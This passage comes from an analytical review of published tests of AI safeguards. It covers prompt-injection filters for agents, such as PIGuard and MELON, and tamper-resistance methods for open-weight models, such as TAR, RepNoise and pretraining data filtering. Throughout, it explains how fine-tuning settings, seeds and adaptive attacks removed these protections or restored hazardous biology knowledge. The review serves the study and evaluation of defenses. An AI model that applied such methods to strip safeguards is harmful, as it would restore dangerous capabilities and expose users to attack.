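PIGuard kept the most protection in these tests. The search succeeded in 71 percent of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 100 percent against the undefended model. But PIGuard also flags a lot of harmless text, and with it the agent completed only 39 percent of its users' tasks, down from 74 percent. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the remaining protection would survive adjusting the filter to raise fewer false alarms. A model that read nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so PIGuard's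 71 percent means little unless the drop in completed tasks is reported with it.

Results also varied with the model being defended. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios without a defense, 47 percent with Spotlighting and 49 percent with PIGuard. PromptGuard made no difference, and the rate with Protect AI was slightly higher, at 81 percent. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses that rearrange the prompt make a model no more robust than having no defense. That is a fair reading of the Gemini results, but it is hard to reconcile with the drop from 75 to 47 percent with Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. They note that the search varies considerably from run to run, and they predict that a larger budget would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini, which may be right.

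Nasr and colleagues calculated the 90 percent attack success rate against Protect AI's filter without counting goals that the filter had made impossible. The filter sometimes misclassified the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and blacked it out. Excluding those goals makes sense for measuring whether attacks can get past the filter. But for an operator who only wants to know how often secrets leak, it makes the filter look worse than it was, even if some of its protection was accidental.

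MELON's two figures correspond to two threat models. The defense implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing the substitute request it uses in the second run. An attacker who knew nothing about the defense still succeeded 76 percent of the time, so MELON failed even when that assumption held. An attacker who had read the paper and the code succeeded 95 percent of the time.

Data Sentinel's result can't be averaged with the others. The attacker tried to make a model do a different job from the one the user had requested, such as classifying messages as spam or normal instead of positive or negative in tone. The 80 percent is the model's accuracy on the attacker's job, and a model choosing between two labels gets some right by chance. Better evidence that the attack worked is that this accuracy was comparable to an undefended model's. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model produced a phrase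 the attacker had chosen. That is a useful test of control, but the outcome is less alarming than an agent sending someone's private data to a stranger.

The contest also measured the share of submissions that worked. On one pair of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 percent with it. By this measure, MELON stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But contestants eventually beat every challenge, so MELON's failure rate is 100 percent if a single success counts as a break. The drop is only suggestive, since contestants differed in skill and effort, and on one version of GPT-5 the rate rose slightly with MELON. The success rate was also often higher with PromptGuard, Spotlighting or Protect AI than with no defense, probably because of differences in who was trying and how hard.

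Low attack success rates are easy to obtain when only a single attempt counts. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, pitted AI attackers against AI agents in 21 scenarios and let the attackers change their approach from round to round. In the first round alone, the success rate was 0 to 1 percent. Such a figure is less reassuring the more often an attacker can try again, and Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power.

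### What the samples leave out

Breaking all thirteen defenses is weaker evidence about defenses in general than it would be if the thirteen had been picked randomly and independently. Three were ensembles, and two were detectors that relied on similar reactions to noise. With random, independent picks, a perfect score would suggest that attackers can break more than 80 percent of published defenses, because at a rate of 80 percent the chance of breaking all thirteen would be 0.8^13, or about 5.5 percent.

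Taking one defense per idea also gives a rare idea the same weight as a common one. Many researchers were improving adversarial training rather than inventing something new, and their work tends to survive. Yao and colleagues tested five such models from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. Their tool brought accuracy at most 0.08 percentage points below AutoAttack's result, and the best model stayed at 62.79 percent. A hand-designed attack might do better, but a random sample of defenses from those years would probably have included several of these models, and some might well have survived. Tramèr and colleagues wanted examples that would help others learn to test defenses, and a dozen variations on adversarial training would have been a poor choice for that.

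Nasr and colleagues chose defenses to cover a range of techniques and did not require that a conference had accepted them. Their twelve include a commercial product and a tip from an online tutorial. They do not seem to have singled out rivals, since members of the team had written the tutorial and helped design StruQ. They were less strict about duplicates than the 2020 team. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard all use the same method with slightly different training data and model sizes, so a rule of one defense per idea might have counted them once.

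The 2025 team also left out "plan-then-execute" systems, in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text cannot add new ones. Nasr and colleagues name three examples, Tool Filter, CaMeL and IPIGuard, and skipped them because the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had similarly set aside the two defenses with mathematical proofs. There is a reasonable case for the 2025 omission, since these systems suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful, but counting the three as unbroken would change the tally from twelve out of twelve to twelve out of fifteen. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such systems on tasks where the right actions depend on what the untrusted text contains, where an attacker would have a better chance.

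## TAR and RepNoise, two safeguards retested within their own claims

The 2020 and 2025 tallies covered defenses against altered inputs. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) did similar work on two safeguards against altered weights, RepNoise and TAR. Their team included Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on the 2017, 2018 and 2020 tallies, and Milad Nasr, who later worked on the 2025 one. The team chose these safeguards because the designers of both had defined a threat model and stated what would count as failure. That makes the two easier to judge than most safeguards, but it also makes them a non-random sample.

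### How the two safeguards work

Domenic Rosati and other researchers proposed RepNoise, short for representation noising, in 2024. It trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful text look like random noise, which is meant to leave an attacker with nothing to build on. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

L = L_retain − α · L_harmful + β · L_noise

L_retain is the model's prediction error on ordinary text, and keeping it low keeps the model useful. L_harmful is the error on harmful questions and answers, which training pushes up because of the minus sign. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. The constants α and β weight the second and third terms.

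TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, has two stages. In the version for hazardous knowledge, the first stage pushes activations on hazardous text toward random vectors, much as RepNoise does. The second stage simulates attacks. Each round of training runs a short fine-tuning attack on the current weights θ, which produces attacked weights, attack(θ). It then adjusts θ so that the attack would have gone worse. The quantity to minimize is

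λ₁ · (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low when the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. Calculating exactly how a small change in θ would alter the result of a many-step attack takes a lot of computation. TAR therefore treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights, calculates a correction for the attacked weights, and applies it to θ.

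Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, found that the choice of L_TR matters a great deal. When they maximized the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the model eventually learned to hold back the simulated attacker at every step.

### What the designers claimed

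According to Qi and colleagues, RepNoise's designers reported that their model still refused over 90 percent of harmful test questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. One pass through 10,000 pairs in batches of four takes 2,500 steps. The claim covers only fine-tuning, not attacks that delete parts of the network. The designers tested three learning rates and acknowledged that higher ones could still break the safeguard.

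TAR's claim has changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract of an early version, Tamirisa and colleagues write that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In that version they allow the attacker 1,000 to 5,000 steps and report 28 test attacks, some as long as 5,000. In the latest version, they write "hundreds of steps" in the abstract and limit the attacker to 500.

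Qi and colleagues tested TAR's early claim with attacks that ran for 1,000 steps, which is within that claim but outside the later one. If a tally always used the latest claim, designers could remove a break from the count by narrowing their claim afterwards. A tally of how well designers test their work should therefore use the claim in place at the time of the test and record the revised claim separately. Someone deciding whether to use TAR today will care more about the revised claim.

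Tamirisa and colleagues released a second version of the TAR model, trained on corrected data, after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the first. In the first version's training data, the text meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities had contained a lot of biology, which weakened the unlearning. Qi and colleagues used the second version for their main results at the request of Tamirisa and colleagues. They also checked with the designers of both safeguards that they had reimplemented the methods correctly.

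### The same attacks with different seeds

Fine-tuning normally involves some chance because the program shuffles the training examples into an order determined by a number called the seed. The released code for RepNoise didn't shuffle, so each attack gave the same result every time. The TAR code was supposed to shuffle, but Qi and colleagues found that another step in the program might have undone the shuffling.

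The retest used five seeds for each attack, with shuffling turned on. For RepNoise, it kept the designers' model, data, code and learning rates. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as an attack on the undefended model. The original paper's result was real, since it reappeared exactly with shuffling off and fell within the range of the five runs, but it was only one result from a wide range.

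The retest of TAR repeated three attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues, its designers, had run on the biology safeguard. Before the attacks, the protected model scored about 25 percent on WMDP-Bio, the same as guessing. The designers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45 percent. In the retest, the best of five runs for each attack scored above 60 percent, close to the original model's score. The designers' reported scores again fell within the range of the retest scores.

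Qi and colleagues argue for reporting the worst result for the defender, because the attacker can choose the seed. If an attack works on one run in five, an attacker who tries five times has about a 67 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^5). But each attempt adds training steps, and five runs of 1,000 steps use 5,000, which just fits the early TAR budget if that budget covers all attempts together. Someone scoring a safeguard by its average run could reasonably call both results partial, but both safeguards failed if judged by their worst run.

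### Other changes of setup

Qi and colleagues then replaced the designers' training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face. Attacks on RepNoise became more consistent and left the model as harmful as the undefended one. One reason may be that the attack written by RepNoise's designers spent part of its training on predicting the question and the blank filler after each answer. Attacks on TAR also became more stable.

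Another flaw in the RepNoise data was that three-quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data used to build the safeguard and to attack it. This overlap could help either the defender or the attacker.

A third change, a gentler learning-rate schedule, affected only TAR. Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's error over time and saw it jump in the first few steps, when the weight updates were extremely large. This resembles the early disruption that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to prevent. The gentler schedule prevented the jump, and the attack then succeeded consistently with the same data and number of steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that much of TAR's protection came from this instability. If so, TAR resembles the obfuscated gradients of 2018 in that both defeated their designers' attacks without making the model much safer.

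All these tests of TAR fall within the early claim, which covers any attack on the weights within the compute limit. None of the 28 original attacks used the gentler schedule, but the designers had not excluded it. In the designers' own tests, the safeguard was largely removed by LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and trains only a small number of added parameters. Only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and the main result was an average over all of them. If 26 attacks left a model at 25 percent and two restored it to 70, the average would be 28 percent. If a safeguard had to survive every attack in its threat model, TAR could have been counted as broken before anyone else tested it.

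Other results are harder to classify as inside or outside a safeguard's claims. RepNoise largely lost its protection after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. Its designers claimed that it would withstand harmful fine-tuning, so a strict reader could put this outside the claim, although the attacker changed the weights in a permitted way and used a similar amount of compute. Qi and colleagues argue that if the model had really lost the harmful information, training on text without that information should not bring it back. Similarly, training a TAR model on text that the safeguard was supposed to leave alone restored most of its WMDP-Bio score.

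One failure of the first TAR model involved no tampering. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from about 25 percent to over 45 percent when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. The standard test compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D. This is not a break under the threat model, because nobody changed the weights, but it shows that the standard test understated the model's starting score. Some of the knowledge an attacker was supposed to recover had never been removed. The second model didn't have this problem.

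### Damage to general ability

Tamirisa and colleagues also claim that TAR preserves the model's harmless abilities. Qi and colleagues tested this without attacking the model. In the table below, higher is better in the first five rows and worse in the last three.

| Test | No safeguard | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
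| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful, informative answers) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| SORRY-bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Perplexity of answers on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The mathematics score fell almost to zero because the model often produced nonsense. The last row covers 100 harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a high value suggests garbled answers. By that measure, the second model was much worse than the first at ordinary biology, although it did better on most of the other tests.

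The MMLU score fell by 16 percent of its original value, more than the 10 percent loss that Hossain and colleagues allow an attacker to cause. The safeguard also made the model more willing to answer other kinds of harmful requests, possibly because the new training had erased some of its earlier refusals.

These results refute part of the claim for TAR, but they don't make the safeguard easier to remove. A tally should list them in a separate column. Otherwise a safeguard could look strong only because it had ruined the model, a problem Tamirisa and colleagues themselves warn about.

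### Steps to recovery for nine safeguards

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly attackers could restore the WMDP-Bio score of models with various safeguards. They report that every earlier method they tested fails under ordinary fine-tuning, including RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati had led the work on. They were comparing these methods with SpecDef, a newer safeguard they designed, so they had some interest in the older ones doing badly. Even so, Rosati's admission that his own method fails is a clear response to a retest.

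In these tests, the attacker trained the model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, and the model was scored on another 255. Each run used batches of six and stopped after three passes through the training questions, or 510 steps. A run stopped earlier if the score rose above 60 percent or the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Rosati and colleagues counted doubled perplexity as a win for the defender, since the attacker had wrecked the model.

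The table gives the average number of steps over three seeds. Learning rates are shown as multiples of the smallest one tested. Where all three runs reached the limit of 510 steps, the final score is in brackets.

| Safeguard | Starting score | Smallest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
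| RR | 25% | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | Over 510 (56%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Over 510 (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 34% | Over 510 (50%) | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | Over 510 (51%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | Over 510 (46%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 23% | Over 510 (44%) | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | Over 510 (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

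At the smallest learning rate, TAR's score hardly changed in 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it passed 60 percent after about 66 steps. Seven of the nine safeguards outlasted the test at the smallest rate, but none did at ten times that rate. Someone who tried only the smallest rate could have reported that 78 percent of the safeguards held.

The 60 percent target is also well above the 48 percent that the model with no safeguard scored at the start, so "recovery" in this table means more than regaining what the safeguard took away. RMU, NPO and SimNPO all finished above 48 percent at the smallest rate, although the table lists them as lasting more than 510 steps. If recovery meant reaching the undefended model's starting score, only four of the nine would have lasted through the test. The undefended model in the TAR paper scored 70.5 percent on biosecurity, so 60 percent doesn't mean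 the same thing in both papers.

Training on WMDP-Bio questions may also teach a model to do well on that kind of test. The undefended model had no safeguard to remove, yet its score rose from 48 to over 60 percent within ten steps at the largest learning rate. Some of TAR's recovery may have the same cause. In their main TAR tests, Qi and colleagues trained on biology text instead, which avoids this problem, but they measured the score only after 1,000 steps, so their results don't show how early it recovered.

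Several entries in the table should not count against anyone's claim, because only some of the methods were meant to resist relearning, and the original claim for RepNoise was about answering harmful questions, not biology tests. Rosati and colleagues also took the table's models from other researchers' published collections, so the TAR row may not describe the exact model that Tamirisa and colleagues released.

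A second experiment is closer to RepNoise's claim. Rosati and colleagues trained the designers' released models on harmful questions and answers until more than 60 percent of the replies were harmful. At the smallest learning rate, 10 percent of RepNoise's replies were harmful after 2,597 steps. At 30 times that rate, the share passed 60 percent after 63 steps, or about 380 examples, although the designers had claimed resistance to 10,000 examples. The failure falls within their claim because the higher rate was the lowest of the three they had tested themselves.

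An undefended model needed 40 steps at the same rate. It was a newer Llama model than the one RepNoise was built on, so the difference between 40 and 63 may not come from the safeguard. TAR had reached 58 percent, just short of the threshold, when its run at the smallest rate ended. At five times that rate, it took 103 steps to reach the threshold, compared with 96 for the undefended model. This is roughly what one would expect, since TAR's designers had claimed only marginal success at protecting refusals, according to Qi and colleagues.

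### Why a step count is an upper bound

The breaking cost of a safeguard is the cost of the cheapest attack that works. If T(s) is the number of steps an attack needs with settings s, then

breaking cost = the smallest T(s) over all settings the attacker could choose

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the number of steps needed to break a safeguard. For TAR, that bound is about 66 steps in this experiment, and better settings could lower it. Rosati and colleagues tried five learning rates with one standard training method in the main comparison. They also found that some other training methods undid earlier safeguards very easily, so 66 may be well above the true minimum.

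TAR withstood 510 steps at the smallest learning rate, but this censored result gives a lower bound on T for that rate alone. An attack at a different rate broke TAR in only 66 steps. To establish a lower bound that holds across settings, a tester would have to show that every available setting fails, and no experiment can try them all. Any claim that TAR "withstood 510 steps" should therefore include the settings used.

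Averaging over seeds adds to the problem. At five times the smallest rate, GradDiff took an average of 223 steps, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures fit two runs that recovered after about 80 steps and a third that had not recovered by 510. An attacker who ran all three at once would have succeeded after about 80 steps, using three times the computing per step.

### Coding the results under two claims

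A single successful attack within N steps and within the threat model breaks a claim of "withstands N steps". To test a claim of "harder to remove", a tester has to compare the protected model with an unprotected one. That claim fails only if the attacker's best attack takes no more effort against the protected model than against the unprotected one. The table applies both rules.

| Result | "Withstands N steps" | "Harder to remove" |
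|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, original attacks with new seeds | Broken at two of three learning rates | Unclear, since the test compared final harmfulness and not speed |
| RepNoise, harmful fine-tuning in 2026 | Broken after 63 steps | Unclear, 63 steps against 40 on a different base model |
| TAR, original attacks with new seeds | Broken for thousands of steps, outside the claim for 500 | Upheld in part, since some runs still failed |
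| TAR, LoRA attacks by its designers | Broken for thousands of steps | Little sign of a benefit |
| TAR, biology questions in 2026 | Broken for thousands and for 500 | Upheld, about 66 steps against 10 |
| First TAR model, changed question format | Not a tampering attack | Not a tampering attack |

Changing TAR's claim from "thousands" of steps to "hundreds" therefore makes it consistent with the 2024 retest but not with the 2026 one, assuming the TAR model in the later test is a faithful copy. Only a claim of fewer than about 66 steps would be consistent with both.

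Under the second rule, TAR has some benefit. With the best learning rate for each, attacking it took more than six times as many steps as attacking the undefended model, and Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may raise an attacker's costs in some cases. But "harder" is too vague to test unless someone says how much harder. Attacking ELM took 20 steps, compared with 10 for the undefended model, and the scores were apparently checked only every ten steps, so the real difference could be smaller. If the claim required at least five times as many steps, only TAR and GradDiff would pass, and at ten times none of the nine safeguards would.

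## Deep Ignorance, a safeguard that outlasted the test

TAR and RepNoise start with a finished model and try to suppress something it has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They removed dual-use biology text, which could help with either medicine or weapons, from the training data and trained new models on the rest. They then attacked the models with about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported that the safeguard still held at the end.

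### The filter and the comparison models

The filter flags any training document that contains at least two of the 6,178 technical terms on a deliberately crude list. A language model extracted the terms from biology papers in the collection that accompanies WMDP-Bio. On a set of labeled documents, the filter caught 98 percent of those with the unwanted knowledge, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged contained that knowledge.

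O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with a "strong" filter, which removed every flagged document: 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. They trained a second model with a "weak" filter, which differed only in the final phase. In that phase, a trained classifier checked the flagged documents and restored many of them, so the filter removed only about 5 percent. Even filtering with the classifier added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

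Deep Ignorance compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model of the same design. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper also tested the unfiltered model with two existing safeguards added. One was circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. The other combined circuit breaking with training against simulated tampering with the activations. The paper left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute to run and earlier tests had found it weak and damaging, so there is no direct comparison between filtering and TAR.

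The table gives the WMDP-Bio scores before any attack.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| 405 that other models could answer from the options alone | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |

On the 868 harder questions, the strong filter removed a little under half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. On the full test, always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, better than either filtered model. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and had each model rate the possible answers one at a time, the filtered models did about as well as chance, while the unfiltered one scored 36 percent. Much of the filtered models' remaining lead over guessing therefore probably came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

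The filter did little damage to the model's other abilities. With the weak filter, the model's score fell from 45.7 to 44.7 percent on MMLU, the general-knowledge test on which TAR lowered a model's score by ten points, and rose slightly on three other general tests. But these models were weak even without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on WMDP-Bio, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used model of similar size, scores 72 percent. Filtering might protect a more capable model less well, since such a model could learn the missing biology faster.

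### An attack that ended before the safeguard failed

In the main test, the attacker trained each model on 24,453 biology papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. This took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The papers include those that the WMDP-Bio questions are based on, so the attacker had highly relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA, and averaged the results.

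Deep Ignorance reports that the filtered models resisted these attacks throughout and outlasted the older safeguards by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. The paper shows post-attack scores only as curves on charts and sets no score at which the safeguard counts as broken. The result is therefore harder to tally, because a censored result needs a definition of failure as well as a stopping point. For example, a filtered model might return to the unfiltered model's original score well before it caught up with an unfiltered model that had received the same extra training.

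The test shows that breaking the safeguard takes more than roughly 10,000 steps with the settings O'Brien and colleagues chose. An attacker using the best settings could need far fewer. The researchers tried to make their attacks strong, but they report only one learning rate for this test, and averaging four runs can hide one that did much better than the others.

O'Brien and colleagues use "lower bound" in a different sense. They write that tests like theirs give a lower bound on the worst behavior an attacker could draw out, and that other attacks would probably draw out more. This bound doesn't guarantee that an attacker must do some minimum amount of work. They also don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, and 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the model's training data.

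It was still a long test for its time. O'Brien and colleagues listed the most steps, the most examples and the largest batch size used in each of ten earlier papers that fine-tuned models to bring out dual-use biology knowledge. Six of the ten used 500 steps or fewer, and four of those used 20 or fewer. The last column below shows steps multiplied by batch size, which is the number of examples the model processed, including repeats.

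| Test | Most steps | Largest batch | Steps × batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps among the ten | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Most steps among the ten | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The new test ran for more than three times as many steps as the longest earlier one and ten times as many as the one by Qi and colleagues. But it used only 2.5 times as many examples as the largest earlier tests, and the earlier test with the most steps was one of those with few examples. The comparison is rough because a paper's largest batch and highest step count may come from different experiments. The entry for Tamirisa and colleagues also leaves out the longer attacks in the early version of the TAR paper.

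The table shows that nobody had published a comparable result for this kind of knowledge at 10,000 steps. Some of the ten tests were short because the attack had already worked, so the table doesn't show that older safeguards would have failed at 10,000 steps, or that the filtered models would have outlasted all of them under the same attack. O'Brien and colleagues mention one other team that reported extensive fine-tuning attacks in 2025 but gave no step counts.

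### Attacks that did succeed

Some attacks that altered the model's internal activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but they failed when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, the test was flawed and the safeguard held, but anyone who used only the standard multiple-choice score would count the safeguard as broken. Adding circuit breaking to the filter made the models more resistant to these attacks.

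Filtering does not stop a model from using the missing information when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the tested models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts this way, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. But none of the models they tested, including those with both safeguards, resisted fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

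Whether this breaks the filter depends on the filter's purpose, which was to keep certain knowledge out of the model. A model that can find an answer in text it is given may still lack that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone with a search tool could find and read the same material without the model. On this view, the attack shows only that a model without the knowledge can still be useful to an attacker.

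The problem with this defense of the filter is that fine-tuning on thousands of biology papers also supplies the missing knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues count that as an attack. A better reason to treat fine-tuning differently from pasting in an abstract is that a successfully fine-tuned model could answer questions whose answers the attacker had never seen. An attacker who pastes in an abstract already has the answer and gets only help in understanding it. That help could matter a good deal to a novice, but the experiment measures it poorly. According to the main text, the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, but the instructions to the question-writing model asked for challenging questions at PhD level.

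It seems fair to count the claim "this model lacks the knowledge" as unbroken by the abstracts and the claim "this model cannot help with this biology" as broken. The combination of filtering and circuit breaking should also count as broken, because circuit breaking was meant to cover the gap that filtering leaves and stopped doing so once the attacker fine-tuned the model.

Safeguards against fine-tuning can also fail against methods that need no training and take less compute. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that such methods could raise attack success rates against TAR and a safeguard called SEAM from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. They attribute this to harmful knowledge that the safeguards had left in the model. A filtered model should contain less of that knowledge, but they did not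 test one.

Filtering seems to offer much less protection when the unwanted behavior doesn't depend on specialized knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose designers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests than an unfiltered version, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest that a model can try to comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge, whereas it learns precise scientific facts only from a small subset of its training documents. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that attacks requiring no training greatly increased harmful answers from three models, including a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining was designed for safety.

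### Retests with benchmark questions

Other researchers have since attacked the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. In their February 2026 comparison of nine safeguards, Rosati and colleagues also tested the strong-filter model. At ten times their smallest learning rate, it lasted all 510 steps, and its score rose only from 40.8 to 47.6 percent. None of the nine other safeguards lasted at that rate. At 30 times the smallest rate, however, the filtered model passed 60 percent after about 126 steps, or roughly 760 examples. O'Brien and colleagues had used 20 times that smallest rate, though with larger batches.

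The two attacks used different training material, so their step counts for breaking the safeguard, over 10,000 and 126, aren't directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on scientific papers. Rosati and colleagues trained them on WMDP-Bio questions and scored them on other questions from the same test. A few hundred questions can't contain much of the biology needed to answer a different set, so the improvement must come from overlap between the questions, tricks that work on this particular test, or knowledge that the filter missed.

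The February results also lack a comparable baseline. The undefended model was a version of Llama, which had learned far more biology than any of the Deep Ignorance models, so the filter may not explain why Llama took 10 steps and the filtered model took 126.

In October, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) provided the missing comparison in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They attacked the strong-filter model and the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* in the same way for 293 steps, again with WMDP-Bio questions. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 steps to reach 60 percent on the training questions, and the filtered model took 150. The gap was much wider on questions held back from training, where the unfiltered model finished at 60.0 percent and the filtered model at 45.3 percent.

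They then rewrote the filtered model's weights so that it gives the same answers but responds differently to training. The table combines the two retests.

| Retest | Model | Steps | Score on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, lower learning rate | Filtered | 510 | 47.6% |
| February, higher learning rate | Filtered | About 126 | 61.8% |
| October | Filtered | 293 | 45.3% |
| October, rewritten to learn faster | Filtered | 293 | 54.0% |
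| October | Unfiltered | 293 | 60.0% |
| October, rewritten to learn more slowly | Unfiltered | 293 | 42.7% |

The test's shortcuts might explain some of these scores. Suppose fine-tuning taught the filtered model to answer all 405 of the easy questions and nothing else. Its score on the full test would be

(405 + 0.347 × 868) ÷ 1,273 ≈ 55 percent

If the held-back questions are typical, shortcuts alone could account for the filtered model's 54.0 percent in October, but probably not for the 61.8 percent in February. Repeating both retests on the 868 harder questions would help settle this.

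In the October paper, Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, and call the original result an artifact of the form in which the weights were stored. They also limit this conclusion to these runs and this number of steps, which makes it easier to defend. Their closest match is between a filtered model rewritten to learn faster than usual and an ordinary unfiltered one. The same rewriting might also speed up the unfiltered model, which would reopen the gap. Slowing the unfiltered model shows that a defender could imitate the filter's apparent benefit without removing any data, but an attacker who knew about the change could presumably reverse it just as easily.

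They also prove, more generally, that measuring what information a model contains at release cannot by itself guarantee that an attacker will need many steps. One of their examples is a model whose final layer produces the same output for every question. The answers can't be extracted from that output, but the earlier layers still compute everything needed to tell the questions apart, and a single step of fine-tuning can restore the right answers. Filtering could leave a similar weakness, because the remaining text may teach a model enough general biology to learn the missing part quickly. The evidence for the 10,000-step result therefore has to come from the attacks themselves, not from the fact that the model never saw the filtered-out text.

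### Attacks that ran until the filter failed

Two other 2026 papers avoid censoring by training filtered models until they match unfiltered ones, though neither uses the Deep Ignorance models or WMDP-Bio. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for models of up to about a billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They used whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest for each model, so their counts are closer to the number of tokens an attacker would actually need than counts from a test at one learning rate would be.

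The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used some 3,000 times as many and reported that they still hadn't overcome the filter. Some of that difference must come from the measure of success. Predicting medical text well depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up long before it learns enough facts to pass an exam. Model size, subject and filters also differ, so the 100,000-token figure can't be used to estimate how many tokens it would take to break Deep Ignorance, which remains unknown.

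Glarou and Jaggi also tried adding active suppression to the filter. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Unlearning after training increased the number by only about half. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues had added false biology documents to the training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering.

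*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a full recovery in models that read protein sequences instead of ordinary text. After enough fine-tuning, a filtered model with 3 billion parameters performed almost exactly as well on tests of viral proteins as an unfiltered one. Larger protein models needed more tokens to recover. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, with the smallest needing 130,000 tokens and the largest 100,000. It is therefore unclear whether filtering would be harder or easier to overcome in a model much larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

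## Measuring tamper resistance on a scale

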